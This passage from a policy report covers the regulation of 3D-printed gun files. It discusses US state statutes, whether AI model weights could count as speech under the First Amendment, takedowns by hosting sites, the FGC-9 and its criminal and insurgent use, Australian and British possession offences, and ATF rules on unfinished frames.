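| Colorado, HB 1144 | None; the sponsors removed a ban on distribution | None for files | Ban on printing guns in force since July 1 |

According to the New Jersey Senate Law and Public Safety Committee's *Statement to Senate, No. 3894* (2025), the state's possession bill would originally have made it a third-degree crime to possess a gun file, whatever the owner meant to do with it. The committee added a requirement of intent and reduced the grade of the offence. FastDemocracy's *Establishes crime of possessing digital instructions to illegally manufacture firearms* (2026) records the signing of the matching Assembly bill. The intent requirement makes the law easier to defend in court. Under the final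 version, a journalist or researcher who keeps a gun file to study it commits no offence, and someone who plans to print the gun has only a weak argument that the state is punishing an idea.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2320* (2026) borrows much of New Jersey's wording but explicitly names computer-controlled mills and unfinished frames. Only federally licensed manufacturers and dealers licensed solely to repair guns may receive files. A second violation is a misdemeanour and later ones are gross misdemeanours. If the sender knowingly or recklessly helps someone barred from having guns to make an untraceable or undetectable one, distribution is a gross misdemeanour the first time and can be a felony after that. The bill took effect immediately as an emergency measure, on March 24 according to LegiList's *HB 2320* (2026).

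An earlier draft of Washington's law would have presumed that anyone with a file intended to break the law, unless the owner showed otherwise. In *SHB 2320*, Walsh (2026) proposed deleting the presumption and then withdrew the amendment, but the offences as passed don't contain the presumption. The state's definition of "distribute" refers to guns and large magazines delivered to people in Washington, and the legislature didn't extend it to files, so a court may have to decide how far the ban applies to a sender in Texas.

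The Colorado General Assembly considered a ban on distributing gun files to unlicensed people in the state. Although the penalty would have been only a civil infraction, the sponsors removed the ban on March 27 to avoid a veto by Governor Jared Polis, according to KUNC's *Democrats abandon effort to ban distribution of 3D gun instructions* (2026). Senator Tom Sullivan, a lead sponsor, told colleagues that the provision had been "a key part" of the bill, ArcaMax reported. Polis signed the rest on May 4, and The Firearm Blog's *Colorado Governor Signs Ban on 3D-Printed Firearms Into Law* (2026) notes that its ban on home production covers milling as well as printing. Because the law restricts making guns but not publishing files, Colorado has no First Amendment case to fight over files.

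New York, which also adopted a mandate for printers, put its new offences into a budget law signed on May 27. LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026) summarizes them as crimes "related to utilizing three-dimensional printers for manufacturing ghost guns and firearm components".

### Applying the five factors to an AI model

Suppose a state copied New Jersey's approach and made it a crime to give unlicensed people the weights of a particular AI model, the code used to train it, or a paper describing it. The developer sues in a court that follows the Third Circuit. The table shows what the court would probably find on each factor.

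| Factor | Weights | Training code | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Billions or trillions of numbers that nobody can read as text | Source code that programmers write and read | Prose, equations and charts |
| Use in context | Most people load them into a program and run them; some researchers study or alter them | Programmers read it, adapt it and run it | People read it |
| Who communicates with whom | Mostly developer to machine; sometimes researcher to researcher | Programmer to programmer, and programmer to machine | Author to reader |
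| Purpose | To produce text, code and other output; sometimes to let others check a result | To train a model, and to show others how | To explain |
| What is communicated | Little that a reader could put into words | The method, step by step | Ideas and findings |
| First Amendment coverage | Uncertain | Probable, with the right facts | Yes |

A court wouldn't need a test for code to recognize that the paper is ordinary speech. The Third Circuit assumed that New Jersey's law didn't cover text files about federal gun statutes. A state that banned a paper because of its technical ideas would have to meet a much stricter standard than intermediate scrutiny.

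Training code closely resembles the software in *Bernstein* and *Junger*. A developer would have to plead who reads the code and what they learn from it, which shouldn't be hard for code that other programmers use and discuss. As *Corley* shows, the state could still win by proving that its law targets what the code does and restricts little else.

Weights are the difficult case. The argument against First Amendment coverage is that automated training produces them, not a human writer, and the person who downloads them passes them to a machine without reading them. That looks like the communication with a computer that *Corley* put outside the First Amendment. Having a person click a button to start the program wouldn't change this, because the Second Circuit held that such a brief human step doesn't turn a function into speech. A ban limited to the weights would also leave people free to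 publish the paper and the training code, which contain the developer's ideas about how to build a model.

On this reasoning, weights have a weaker claim to count as speech than gun files do. Anyone with the right software can open a gun design, turn it around on the screen and see how the parts fit together, while someone who opens a file of weights sees a very long list of numbers.

The argument for coverage has two main parts, which suit different plaintiffs. The first is that publishing weights helps research by letting other scientists test the publisher's claims, examine how the model works inside and build on the result. A paper alone doesn't allow that, just as a description of an encryption algorithm is a poor substitute for the algorithm. If a researcher could show that weights are a normal means of scientific exchange in machine learning, the case would look a lot like *Bernstein*,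 where evidence of actual use persuaded the majority.

The other part is about what the model produces. Unlike a gun file, which is used to make a gun, a language model's weights are used to produce text for people to read. Developers also use training to decide what the model will refuse and how it will treat disputed subjects. Blackman and Flores quote Justice Amy Coney Barrett's remark, in a 2024 case about social media, that an algorithm may "simply implement human beings' inherently expressive choice". On this view, a state that bans a model because of the answers it gives is regulating speech based on its content.

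This second argument is weaker than it seems. The developer doesn't know what users will ask, so it can't have any particular answer in mind when it publishes the weights. A reply to a stranger's question two years after release can hardly be called the developer's message. When the model writes and runs an attack on a computer network, its output is itself functional code. The research argument is stronger because it depends on what people demonstrably do with the file.

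The outcome would also depend on how the state wrote its law. The Third Circuit looks at the particular use of code that a regulation burdens, so the First Amendment could cover the same weights in one case and not in another. A ban on giving the weights to anyone would burden researchers along with everyone else, but a state would burden hardly any scientific exchange if it only banned supplying them to someone the sender knows is planning an attack. Washington's heavier penalty for knowingly or recklessly helping a prohibited person make a gun is closer to this narrower ban.

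Blackman and Flores object that the five factors are especially unfair to new technology, because a plaintiff must supply something like an expert's explanation before the case has properly begun. That could be a serious obstacle for a hobbyist but would be a small one for an AI company, which has engineers to write the explanation and download figures to include in it. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, because the court accepted that some code qualifies.

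For a model from a Chinese company such as Moonshot AI, the more likely plaintiff is an American who hosts the weights or wants to download them. The gun-file case also has plaintiffs of that kind, members of the Second Amendment Foundation who want to receive Defense Distributed's files and publish their own.

If a court found that the First Amendment covered the weights, the state would have to show that its ban served a real purpose, and the model's marginal uplift would be evidence on that question. A state would struggle to justify banning one model while its residents could lawfully download another that was just as useful to an attacker. It would have a better case against a new model that gave attackers substantially more help than anything already available, particularly before the first release, which could not be undone. The Fifth Circuit gave weight to that kind of irreversibility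 in its 2016 ruling on gun files.

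## Takedowns and pressure on file-hosting sites

A website can remove gun files even if no law requires it to. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private hosts, and users accept a site's rules when they open an account. A site that hosts AI models can remove one on the same basis. Some American prosecutors have asked companies to take gun files down, which is faster than passing a law and defending it in court for years. But this works only if the company agrees. Thingiverse, a large general library of 3D designs, cooperated in 2025. Groups that exist to publish gun files have not, and California is now suing one of them.

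### What sites ban

Facebook started removing blueprints for printed guns in August 2018, during the dispute over Defense Distributed's planned release (Fortune, 2018). The Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group, objected that such bans restrict free speech, according to the trade publication 3D Printing Industry.

A site that bans gun files has to decide what counts as one. Thingiverse bans designs for working firearms, critical gun parts and accessories that make a gun more lethal. It allows costume props, airsoft models and toys, according to Tom's Hardware's *We spoke with Thingiverse about its new AI-driven ghost gun detection*. Thangs, another design site, is stricter about appearance. Its *Content Policy* prohibits realistic replicas as well as working components. The distinctions can be very fine. Weinberg wrote that the printing service Shapeways allowed most gun grips but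 not those with a built-in slot for the magazine, which it considered functional parts.

Thingiverse had banned weapons long before 2025, and people uploaded them anyway. The prosecutors mainly wanted it to enforce its own rule.

### The Manhattan District Attorney's letters

In late March 2025, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg wrote to the Chinese 3D-printer maker Creality, asking it to remove gun files from its file-sharing site, forbid gun-making in its user agreement, and install software in its printers to detect common gun parts and block them from being printed. According to 3D Printing Journal (2025), Bragg asked for a meeting but didn't threaten to prosecute, and Creality had not commented by the time of the journal's report.

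The letter said that New York City police seized 438 untraceable guns in 2024, up from 17 in 2018. Most seized ghost guns come from kits, so those figures are weak evidence about gun files.

Bragg had little law to back up a threat. Sharing files for auto sears, a type of conversion device, was still legal in New York in May 2025, according to 3D Printing Industry. Bragg was backing a bill that would let prosecutors charge people who share gun files as well as people who make or sell the guns, according to the New York State Senate. The First Amendment also limits how far American officials can go in coercing a company to stop hosting speech, though they may ask it to.

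Investigators from Bragg's office and the New York police also searched Thingiverse and found hundreds of design files for weapons. In July 2025 the company announced that it was improving its moderation "following discussions with the Manhattan District Attorney's Office", according to ABC News' *Digital design firm agrees to block 3D guns* (2025). *Did New York D.A. Really Convince a Website to Ban Firearm Files?* (2025), from the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, argued that Bragg "had nothing to do with the decision", since Thingiverse already banned weapons. The rule did already exist, but Thingiverse itself linked the new enforcement to its talks with Bragg's office.

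### How Thingiverse checks uploads

Software can detect gun files by comparing each upload with a library of known ones, which catches copies but may miss altered versions. It can also look for gun-like shapes, which may catch new designs but will flag toys and props too. Tom's Hardware describes Thingiverse's system as an AI tool that flags suspicious-looking uploads, so it probably relies at least partly on shape.

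Arun Chapman, who writes the company's blog, told Tom's Hardware that the new AI only flags designs and that a person always decides whether to remove one. ABC News reported that the technology would detect and remove gun files, which makes the process sound more automatic than Chapman described. Human review protects people who upload toy blasters, but it takes staff time. Thingiverse has more than six million designs, so if the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, someone would have to check more than 60,000 harmless files.

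Thingiverse has few people to do that. MyMiniFactory, another design-sharing company, bought it in January 2026 and runs it with three managers and a team of ten, according to 3D Printing Industry's *Thingiverse Reboot Targets Creator Pay Tools and Tighter AI Controls*. The new managers decided not to rely on automated detection to identify AI-generated designs, because software has trouble classifying 3D shapes reliably and mistakes would hurt legitimate creators. Recognizing a gun part may well be easier than working out whether an AI made a design, but mistakes would affect legitimate creators in the same way.

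Bragg's office checked Thingiverse again after the change and found that a "significant number" of the files were no longer available, ABC News reported. The office gave no percentage. It looked for files its investigators had already found, so the check is weak evidence of how many other gun files were on the site or how quickly Thingiverse catches new ones.

### Printer makers were harder to persuade

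In the week of the Thingiverse announcement, Bragg wrote to Bambu Lab, another Chinese printer maker, asking it to build in software that detects attempts to print guns and to turn it on by default. A different company already offered similar software as an option, which checks print jobs against a database of gun designs and looks for the shapes of gun parts. Bragg also asked Bambu Lab to add an explicit ban on making illegal weapons to its user agreement, which didn't mention weapons.

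Eleven months later, on June 29, 2026, twenty members of a coalition that Bragg co-chairs wrote to Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge (Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies*, 2026). They asked for blocking technology in every 3D printer sold in the United States and for meetings with the companies. The renewed request suggests that the earlier letters to Creality and Bambu Lab had achieved little, at least on blocking. By then New York had passed a law requiring blocking technology in printers sold in the state.

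The different results make commercial sense. Thingiverse could remove a few hundred files that broke its own rules without upsetting many users. A printer maker that adds blocking software has to change its product, and the software will stop some customers from printing harmless objects.

### Lawsuits against publishers

A committed publisher has no reason to stop because of a polite letter. On February 6, 2026, California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney sued the Gatalog Foundation, a Florida group that publishes gun files, along with a related company and three individuals. Their complaint, *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, relies mainly on two state laws. One, in force since 2023, prohibits distributing gun-making code to anyone in California who isn't a federally licensed gun manufacturer, with exceptions for the police and the military. The other took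 effect on January 1, 2026, and covers anyone who knowingly, willfully or recklessly helps or encourages people to make guns illegally.

These laws provide for civil lawsuits, while New Jersey's ban carries prison time. California is seeking an injunction and $25,000 from each defendant for each violation of either law. If a court counted each of the roughly 240 files that a state analyst downloaded in January 2026 as one violation, each defendant would owe about $6 million under the 2023 law alone. The state is also seeking smaller penalties under its unfair-competition law and any profits the defendants made.

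The analyst had first downloaded the group's files, then just over 200, in June 2024 from a computer with a California internet address. The collection grew by about a fifth over the next year and a half, even though it was already illegal to distribute such files to most Californians. The law by itself evidently didn't make this publisher stop or block visitors from the state.

Officials also used one of the designs to make a working handgun. Each frame took about seven and a half hours to print, and assembly took an hour. That is good evidence that the file works, but an agent from the state's Bureau of Firearms assembled the gun, and a beginner might take far longer or fail.

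California sued the publishers rather than the outside platform that stores their files. An injunction could stop the publishers from distributing files to Californians, but it wouldn't delete copies other people already have. *Information Warfare* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA), attacked the suit as an attempt to expand officials' power at the expense of the First and Second Amendments. The related company, CTRLPew, is suing both officials in the Florida case over gun files.

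No ruling on California's claims had been reported by October 10, 2026. On that date, *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (Sharp, 2026) described the suit as part of a wider campaign by the state and its local governments. San Diego County had just sued Polymaker, which makes plastic filament for 3D printers, alleging that the company deliberately marketed filament to Californians for making illegal guns. Filament has many ordinary uses, so the case seems to depend on how Polymaker advertised it.

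Private groups can sue too. Everytown brought a copyright claim after two designers released gun files that used its name or logo, according to Basra's *Lawsuits, Rivalries, and Trolls* (2024). The defendants settled and agreed to remove the infringing files from two platforms. But Everytown had no copyright in the gun designs themselves, so a suit like this probably can't stop anyone from publishing the same design under another name and without the logo.

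### How much is still on mainstream sites

The best available count of what people could already download comes from *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI models that turn a photograph into a 3D shape. The researchers searched by hand for 83 objects on three mainstream design-sharing sites, including Thingiverse. They found something broadly similar for 71 of the objects (86%) and a precise match for 35 (42%).

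The study's figures cover knuckledusters, keys and fake card-reader parts used for fraud, as well as gun files. The exact matches included well-known mass-market guns, while accessories for unusual guns were mostly missing. But Liu and colleagues compared shapes, and a file can have the shape of a pistol without producing anything that fires, so some of the matches could be props that the sites allow.

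One of the three sites blocked searches for several major gun brands but not for others. Blocking a search term makes a file harder to find without removing it. The study can't show whether Thingiverse's new system worked without a similar search from before July 2025. It does show that general-purpose sites still had many weapon-related designs, despite the rules against them.

### Casual and determined users

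Critics say that takedowns just move files elsewhere. The technology site The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Leading 3D Printing Site Bans Firearm Files*, argued that Thingiverse's removals were unlikely to slow the spread of printed weapons because many other sites offer gun designs. Bragg's office conceded to ABC News that the measure wouldn't stop ghost guns, but said the goal was to make designs harder to find. Both could be right, since takedowns may deter people who are casually looking for designs but not those determined to find them.

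The critics are right that takedowns don't stop people determined to make a gun or publish gun files. The Liberator stayed available after the State Department had Defense Distributed remove it in 2013, and the Gatalog Foundation's collection grew under a state ban. Basra describes a prominent designer who returned under a new name after Reddit banned him, and again after Twitter did. A senator had lobbied for the Twitter ban, and the designer responded by releasing a new printable magazine. Basra also found that YouTube enforced its firearms policy inconsistently, leaving up some instructional videos while removing others that apparently contained no instructions. These cases don't show how many people switched sites after a takedown, but they do show that anyone who kept looking could find files.

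Bragg's argument is about casual users, who might come across a gun file while browsing or search once on a familiar site and give up. Such people surely exist, since many schools use Thingiverse and some of its visitors are children who would never look for a specialist gun site. According to Good Morning America, Bragg also said that felons and minors were assembling many of the guns. But there is no direct evidence of how many people give up after a failed search, or how many of those would otherwise have made a gun.

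Takedowns probably deter few people from making complete guns. Someone willing to buy the parts, print the frame and assemble the gun is unlikely to be put off by having to search a second site. A takedown could also send a persistent beginner to a site with more reliable designs. According to California's complaint, the Gatalog Foundation's leaders approve each file before release, and most files come with instructions, whereas Thingiverse hosts whatever its users upload.

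The case for takedowns is stronger for conversion devices than for complete guns. A conversion device takes much less work to make, so finding the file is a larger share of the work. Some people might print one on impulse if the file turned up in an ordinary search, but not bother to hunt for it. Voluntary removal was also the only way to get these files off a site in New York in 2025, because sharing them was legal.

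The French printer maker Dagoma worked with an advertising agency to release fake gun files that don't produce a working gun, hoping to frustrate people searching for real ones, 3D Printing Industry reported. This too would mostly affect casual users, because experienced hobbyists can ask one another which files work.

Design-sharing sites could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how often people searched for and downloaded gun-part files before and after a takedown. Police could provide more by recording where the maker of each seized printed gun got the file. If many of the files came from general-purpose sites, Bragg's argument would look much stronger.

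## The FGC-9 in countries with strict gun licensing

An American who prints a pistol frame can buy the barrel, slide and springs like ordinary hardware. In countries that license those parts too, a file for a frame is of little use by itself, because its owner still needs a dealer or a smuggler to get the rest. The FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun whose designer released the files in March 2020, avoids this problem because its unprinted parts are all general goods that gun laws didn't cover. The initials stand for "fuck gun control" and the number for its 9mm ammunition.

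Unlike the American cases, the FGC-9 can show, at least partly, what happens when a country controls the important parts of a gun and designers set out to do without them.

### The designer and his arrest

Rajan Basra, a researcher at the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation (ICSR) at King's College London, identified the FGC-9's designer as Jakob Duygu, a former German soldier from a Kurdish family. In The Conversation's *Gun control is dead, and we killed it*, Basra describes how he identified Duygu from archived posts, reused pictures and habits of punctuation. Duygu had adapted a 2017 design called the Shuty AP9. In interviews, under a pseudonym, he defended gun ownership as a human right. His anonymous posts were often racist and antisemitic, and some encouraged right-wing terrorism.

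A gun takes longer to build when the maker avoids licensed parts. Duygu, who had every reason to make the FGC-9 sound easy, estimated that a novice would need eight days to make one, while Lothe's figures imply about a day for a pistol with factory-made metal parts. Duygu's building manual is 110 pages long, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right Networks* (2025).

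German police raided Duygu's flat in late June 2021, after months of investigation. An online purchase that looked suspicious had reportedly led them to him. They found a 3D printer, phones, hard drives and a laptop, but no weapons, and left him free. He died two days later, at 28. An autopsy couldn't establish the cause but ruled out suicide and foul play. By then he had released an improved version of the FGC-9, and other people had copies of all the files. Basra found that they were still relatively easy to get.

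### Where the gun turned up

Extremists were among the early users of printed guns. Basra (2022), in *The Future is Now*, counted at least nine cases since 2019 in which extremists, terrorists or paramilitaries in Europe and Australia had made or tried to make printed guns. One was Stephan Balliet's attack in Germany in October 2019, five months before the FGC-9 came out. Balliet failed to get into a synagogue and killed two people nearby. He had made dozens of weapons at home, some of them with a printer, and they jammed often.

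Basra's article in The Conversation describes several later cases involving the FGC-9 or its variants. Four of them ended in court.

| Place and date | What the defendants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bradford, England, 2022 | Three men tried to sell printed guns to other criminals; police found an FGC-9 in a car and parts at a house | 37 years in prison between them |
| Finland, 2022 | Neo-Nazis made FGCs and posted videos of themselves shooting at an immigrant family's letterbox | Prison for three men, for crimes with terrorist intent |
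| Germany, after the Covid lockdowns began | A man angry about the lockdowns assembled an FGC-9 at home | Suspended prison sentence |
| England, 2023 | Jacob Graham, a student, printed FGC-9 parts and published a guide to committing terrorism | 13 years in prison |

Basra reports nobody wounded in any of the four cases. In a fifth case, at Easter 2022, two masked members of Óglaigh na hÉireann, a dissident republican group in Northern Ireland, carried a smaller-calibre version of the FGC-9 at a commemoration. It was the first time paramilitaries there had appeared with printed guns.

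*Printing Terror*, a study published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, has the largest count, with 35 incidents worldwide involving right-wing extremists. It finds four main motives: ideology and symbolism, adding to conventional guns, avoiding a legal purchase that might alert the police, and making money. Access to the files probably makes the most difference to people who can't risk applying for a licence.

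Police in Australia say they seize the FGC-9 more often than any other printed gun, according to *Daring AM*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com. The article also mentions a seizure of 21 home-made printed guns in Western Australia. In December 2024, Lord Harris, a British peer, told the House of Lords, without giving figures, that a printed gun was now "the firearm of choice for young men in Australia and New Zealand".

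In the same debate, recorded in Hansard (2024), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson said that British police had found no viable fully printed firearm. They had seized printed parts or related items 25 times in 2023. The FGC-9 isn't fully printed, because it has metal parts. Police had found an FGC-9 in Bradford two and a half years before the debate.

British crime figures don't separate 3D-printed guns from other firearms, as a minister confirmed in UK Parliament's *Firearms* (2026), so they can't show whether cases involving printed guns are rising. A criminologist quoted by Jacques (2025), in *Regulation of 'sale and distribution of 3D printing devices' needed*, saw an "upward trend" in such cases, but total recorded firearms offences fell by 16%, to 5,053, in the latest year the minister cited.

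### Myanmar

Fighters opposed to Myanmar's military government have used the FGC-9 more than anyone else. They have published pictures and videos of dozens of FGC-9s and a longer-barrelled variant. One rebel leader said they used the guns in hit-and-run ambushes to capture more powerful factory-made weapons from soldiers. The FGC-9 can therefore matter a lot to a force that starts with almost no weapons.

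GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that government forces caught people moving 11 printed guns through a conflict zone. The guns looked well made in the authorities' photographs. The Brussels Times' *3D printed weapons* reports that the rebels chose printed guns because conventional ones were scarce, and that thousands of engineering students were involved.

Other armed groups have shown interest. GNET (2026) cites a July 2024 United Nations report that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, was experimenting with 3D printing for weapons and drone parts. That is much weaker evidence than photographs of rebels carrying the guns in battle.

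### New South Wales and the crime of having a file

The Australian state of New South Wales banned possession of gun files more than four years before the FGC-9 existed. Section 51F of its Firearms Act makes it a crime to possess a digital blueprint for making a firearm on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine. The offence took effect on November 24, 2015, according to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Firearms and prohibited weapons offences*, a guide for judges.

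The maximum sentence for possessing such a file is 14 years in prison, the same as for possessing an unlicensed pistol. For an unlicensed gun of a less restricted type, such as an ordinary hunting rifle, the maximum is five years.

Unlike New Jersey's new possession offence, section 51F doesn't require any intention to make a gun. *Possession of Digital Blueprints for Manufacture of Firearms*, a copy of the section in the GunPolicy.org library, includes an exemption for anyone licensed to make the gun concerned, as well as defences for innocent possession, conduct for the public benefit and approved research.

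Sentences are usually well below the maximum, according to *3D printed guns NSW*, a guide by the defence firm O'Brien Solicitors. A magistrate hears the case unless the prosecutor asks for a higher court.

Three cases illustrate how police and prosecutors come to use the offence. TechNadu's *Man Arrested in Australia for Possession of Firearm 3D Printing Blueprints* describes a suspect whose purchase of legal metal parts revealed his plans. Jameson Law's *3D Printed Firearms and Criminal Law in NSW* discusses a raid at Blackheath in which police found gun parts as well as files. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Sydney Man Faces Prison over 3D Printed Replica Firearms* explains the offence while discussing a man who had printed replicas of guns from *Stargate* and the video game *Halo*.

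All three men had bought or made something physical, so none of the cases shows police catching someone who only had a file. This is unsurprising, because police can't see a file on a private computer until someone searches it. The offence probably serves mostly as an extra charge, or to charge someone who has the file and the parts but hasn't finished the gun.

The ban has not kept printed guns out of the state. *Daring AM* reports that police there seized extensive supplies of printed gun parts, and those seizures came years after the ban. Some people may have obeyed the law and never downloaded a file, but seizure figures can't show how many.

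### More possession laws in 2025 and 2026

When Sydney Criminal Lawyers wrote about the replica case, New South Wales was the only Australian state with a specific ban on gun files. South Australia's possession offence began on January 31, 2026, according to Talon Legal's *New 3D Firearm Blueprint Offences in SA* (2026). By then, Australia's federal, state and territory leaders had agreed to strengthen gun laws after a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney on December 14, 2025.

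The federal parliament went much further than New South Wales in what it covered. The Australian Parliament's *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Firearms and Customs Laws) Act 2026* (2026) creates offences of using the internet or a phone service to access, share, advertise or ask for material on making guns, and of possessing such material obtained that way. Each carries up to five years in prison. The main features are:

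- The material includes anything that gives instructions for making or modifying a gun, a gun part or an explosive, or that "supports or facilitates" doing so. A written manual counts, with or without a digital model.
- It counts even if nobody could make a working gun from it.
- Sending someone a link is enough.
- The prosecution has to prove that the person was at least reckless about what the material was.
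- The possession offence covers files that people downloaded before the law began.

The exceptions are for licensed gun businesses, police work, court cases, public officials and reasonable academic research. None is specifically for journalism, so a reporter who opened the FGC-9 manual to check a claim about it would have to qualify under one of these.

The Australian Capital Territory government's *Firearms (Public Safety) Amendment Bill 2026 Explanatory Statement* (2026) says that banning possession of gun files allows police to step in before anyone makes a gun. That could matter in cases like Duygu's, where police found a printer and hard drives in the flat but no weapon. The government accepted that the proposed offence limits freedom of expression, which the territory's human rights law protects, but called the limits minor. It didn't expect the offence to cover a diagram of a gun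 in a book. Researchers would need the firearms registrar's approval, and artists would get no exception.

The Northern Territory Legislative Assembly's *Firearms Amendment Act 2026* (2026) defines possession to include control of a blueprint stored on another person's computer, inside or outside the territory. A ban on possessing model weights would need a similar rule, because people often run large models on rented servers.

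Britain moved more slowly. Possessing and sharing gun files was legal there until recently, according to Preet Kaur Gill (2025), the member of parliament who campaigned for a ban. In January 2025 the government announced a new offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, as part of a border security bill. The bill became law on December 2, 2025 (UK Government, *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025*). The Home Office's *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill 2025* (2025) lists the offence among new ones on "articles for use in serious crime", which cover importing, making, supplying and possessing them. That suggests the British offence requires a closer link to crime than the New South Wales one does. Some parts of the Act had still not taken effect in June 2026 (UK Parliament, *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025*, 2025).

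British prosecutors could already use other laws against people who had both printed guns and extremist documents. In November 2025 a court sentenced a man named Adamski to 15 years. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, a jury had convicted him of sharing terrorist publications and possessing a document for terrorist purposes, and he had admitted possessing prohibited firearms.

Countries in the European Union prohibit making and owning home-made guns, but their laws on printable gun files differ. In some, possessing such a file is a crime, according to *3D Printed Guns in Europe*, another 3DPrint.com article.

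### How designers got round the control on parts

Controls on barrels and other metal parts stayed effective for only a few years after people began sharing printable guns. The 2013 Liberator needed no factory barrel, but it fired only one shot at a time. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, from RSIS in Singapore, groups the Shuty and the FGC-9 as guns that combine printed parts with unregulated materials. Designers had a first version of this workaround, the Shuty, by 2017 and a popular one, the FGC-9, by 2020.

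The FGC-9's designers deliberately avoided parts controlled under European law, and the published list of those parts showed them what they had to replace. Once one person had solved the problem and posted the solution, others could use it without having to solve the problem themselves.

Schroeder, Florquin and colleagues at the Small Arms Survey write in *Privately Made Firearms in the European Union* that criminals increasingly see home-made guns as workable substitutes for factory-made ones, and that this is gradually weakening national controls. Their judgement covers all privately made guns, including those made without 3D printing, and not only the FGC-9.

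Still, someone who makes a gun without licensed parts can be noticed. An online purchase reportedly exposed Duygu, and buying metal parts exposed the suspect in New South Wales. Both purchases were apparently legal. These two cases don't show how many similar purchases went unnoticed. Governments could control more of these goods, but they would then be licensing things that many people buy for ordinary reasons, and designers could change the parts again.

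### Ammunition and the small number of attacks

The recorded FGC-9 cases in Europe are mostly arrests, displays and attempts to sell. Balliet's is the only fatal attack among the European cases that Basra describes, and it happened before the FGC-9 was released. If the FGC-9 had made licensing useless, there should have been many shootings with it in Europe by now.

These counts have gaps. Basra's nine cases and the 35 in *Printing Terror* involve extremists, so they leave out most ordinary crime. Police may also record an FGC-9 as a sub-machine gun, without noting that it was home-made. The Small Arms Survey's *Privately Manufactured Firearms Seizure Research in Europe* describes a project to find out how well European seizure databases capture home-made guns. But a fatal terrorist shooting with a printed gun would attract a lot of publicity, so researchers have probably missed few of those.

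Ammunition is one plausible reason for the low number. Every gun needs it, however the gun was made, and each round can be fired only once. Lord West, a former Home Office minister, told the Lords that in government he had pressed for a focus on bullets because guns are "pretty useless" without them. Ammunition controls also apply to designs that don't exist yet, whereas a list of controlled parts has to be rewritten as designs change.

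Strict ammunition rules don't stop everyone. The Brussels Times calls ammunition the last barrier for someone with an FGC-9, but says it is widely available on the illegal market. In November 2026 a British court jailed Luke Fortune, 23, from near Bristol, for 13 years and eight months. He had built a printed sub-machine gun and sent it through the post, according to the National Crime Agency's *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed for 13 years*. Officers had arrested him over that gun and for buying more than 1,000 bullets, 35 blank-firing guns and three antique firearms. Fortune made money by converting guns, and the printed gun was a small part of his business.

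His case also shows substitution, since criminals who can convert a blank-firing pistol don't need to spend eight days building an FGC-9. Some of the apparent success of ammunition controls may come from criminals preferring other illegal guns. Policing also explains some of it, because officers caught Graham and the Bradford sellers before anyone used the guns in an attack. And few people in these countries want to carry out a shooting.

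Rebels in Myanmar had the same files and used them far more than people in Europe did. They were fighting a war, held territory where the police couldn't arrest them, and could take guns and ammunition from soldiers. With so many differences, the comparison can't isolate the effect of ammunition. But the rebels' use of the FGC-9 makes it hard to argue that Europe has had few attacks because the gun is too poor for anyone to use.

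Designers have also started working on ammunition. Duygu's group published a guide to making 9mm rounds at home. In the 2024 debate, two peers worried that people would soon print bullets, and Lord West said that Britain would then have to look at the problem "in a very different way". None of the European or Australian cases described here involved an attack with home-made 9mm rounds after the guide appeared.

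## United States rules on gun kits and unfinished frames

The FGC-9's designers had to replace every part that European law controls. US federal law controls only one part, the frame or receiver, and for years companies sold it almost finished. Because the customer still had to do a little drilling and filing, the part did not count as a firearm, and companies could mail it to anyone without a serial number or a background check. Sellers called these parts "80%" frames, a term with no meaning in federal law, and some sold them in complete kits.

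The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, used to decide whether an unfinished frame was legally a firearm mainly by which manufacturing steps its maker had completed. Manufacturers could learn which steps would make it a firearm and stop just before them. In 2022 ATF replaced this approach with a broader test of how easily someone could finish the frame.

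### What the 2022 rule covers

The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm as a weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition also includes "the frame or receiver of any such weapon". Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Bondi, Attorney General, et al. v. Vanderstok, et al* (2025) explains that the 2022 rule interprets both parts. A kit counts as a firearm if its contents are designed to become a working gun or can readily become one. An incomplete or disassembled frame counts as a frame if someone can readily make it work.

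ATF decides what "readily" means for a particular product by considering eight factors, including the time, skill, equipment and expense needed to finish it. The list isn't exhaustive, and the factors have no fixed weights. Raw material is exempt. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), a casting or printed body can come under the rule only once it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished gun component.

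ATF treats an unfinished receiver for an AR-15-type rifle as a firearm only if the seller supplies tools or jigs (guides for drilling and cutting) that could make it work, according to Stempel (2026), in *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords 'ghost guns' challenge*. Customers can buy the tools and jigs separately. ATF was stricter about pistols, telling dealers in December 2022 that the common unfinished pistol frames were firearms even when sold alone.

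| Product or activity | Position under the federal rule |
|---|---|
| Selling a complete pistol kit that a beginner can readily assemble | Same duties as selling a finished gun |
| Selling a common type of unfinished pistol frame alone | Same duties |
| Selling an unfinished AR-15-type receiver with a jig | Same duties |
| Selling the same receiver without tools or a jig | Generally not covered |
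| Selling a block of metal or a spool of printer plastic | Not covered |
| Making a gun at home for personal use | Generally legal, with no serial number required |

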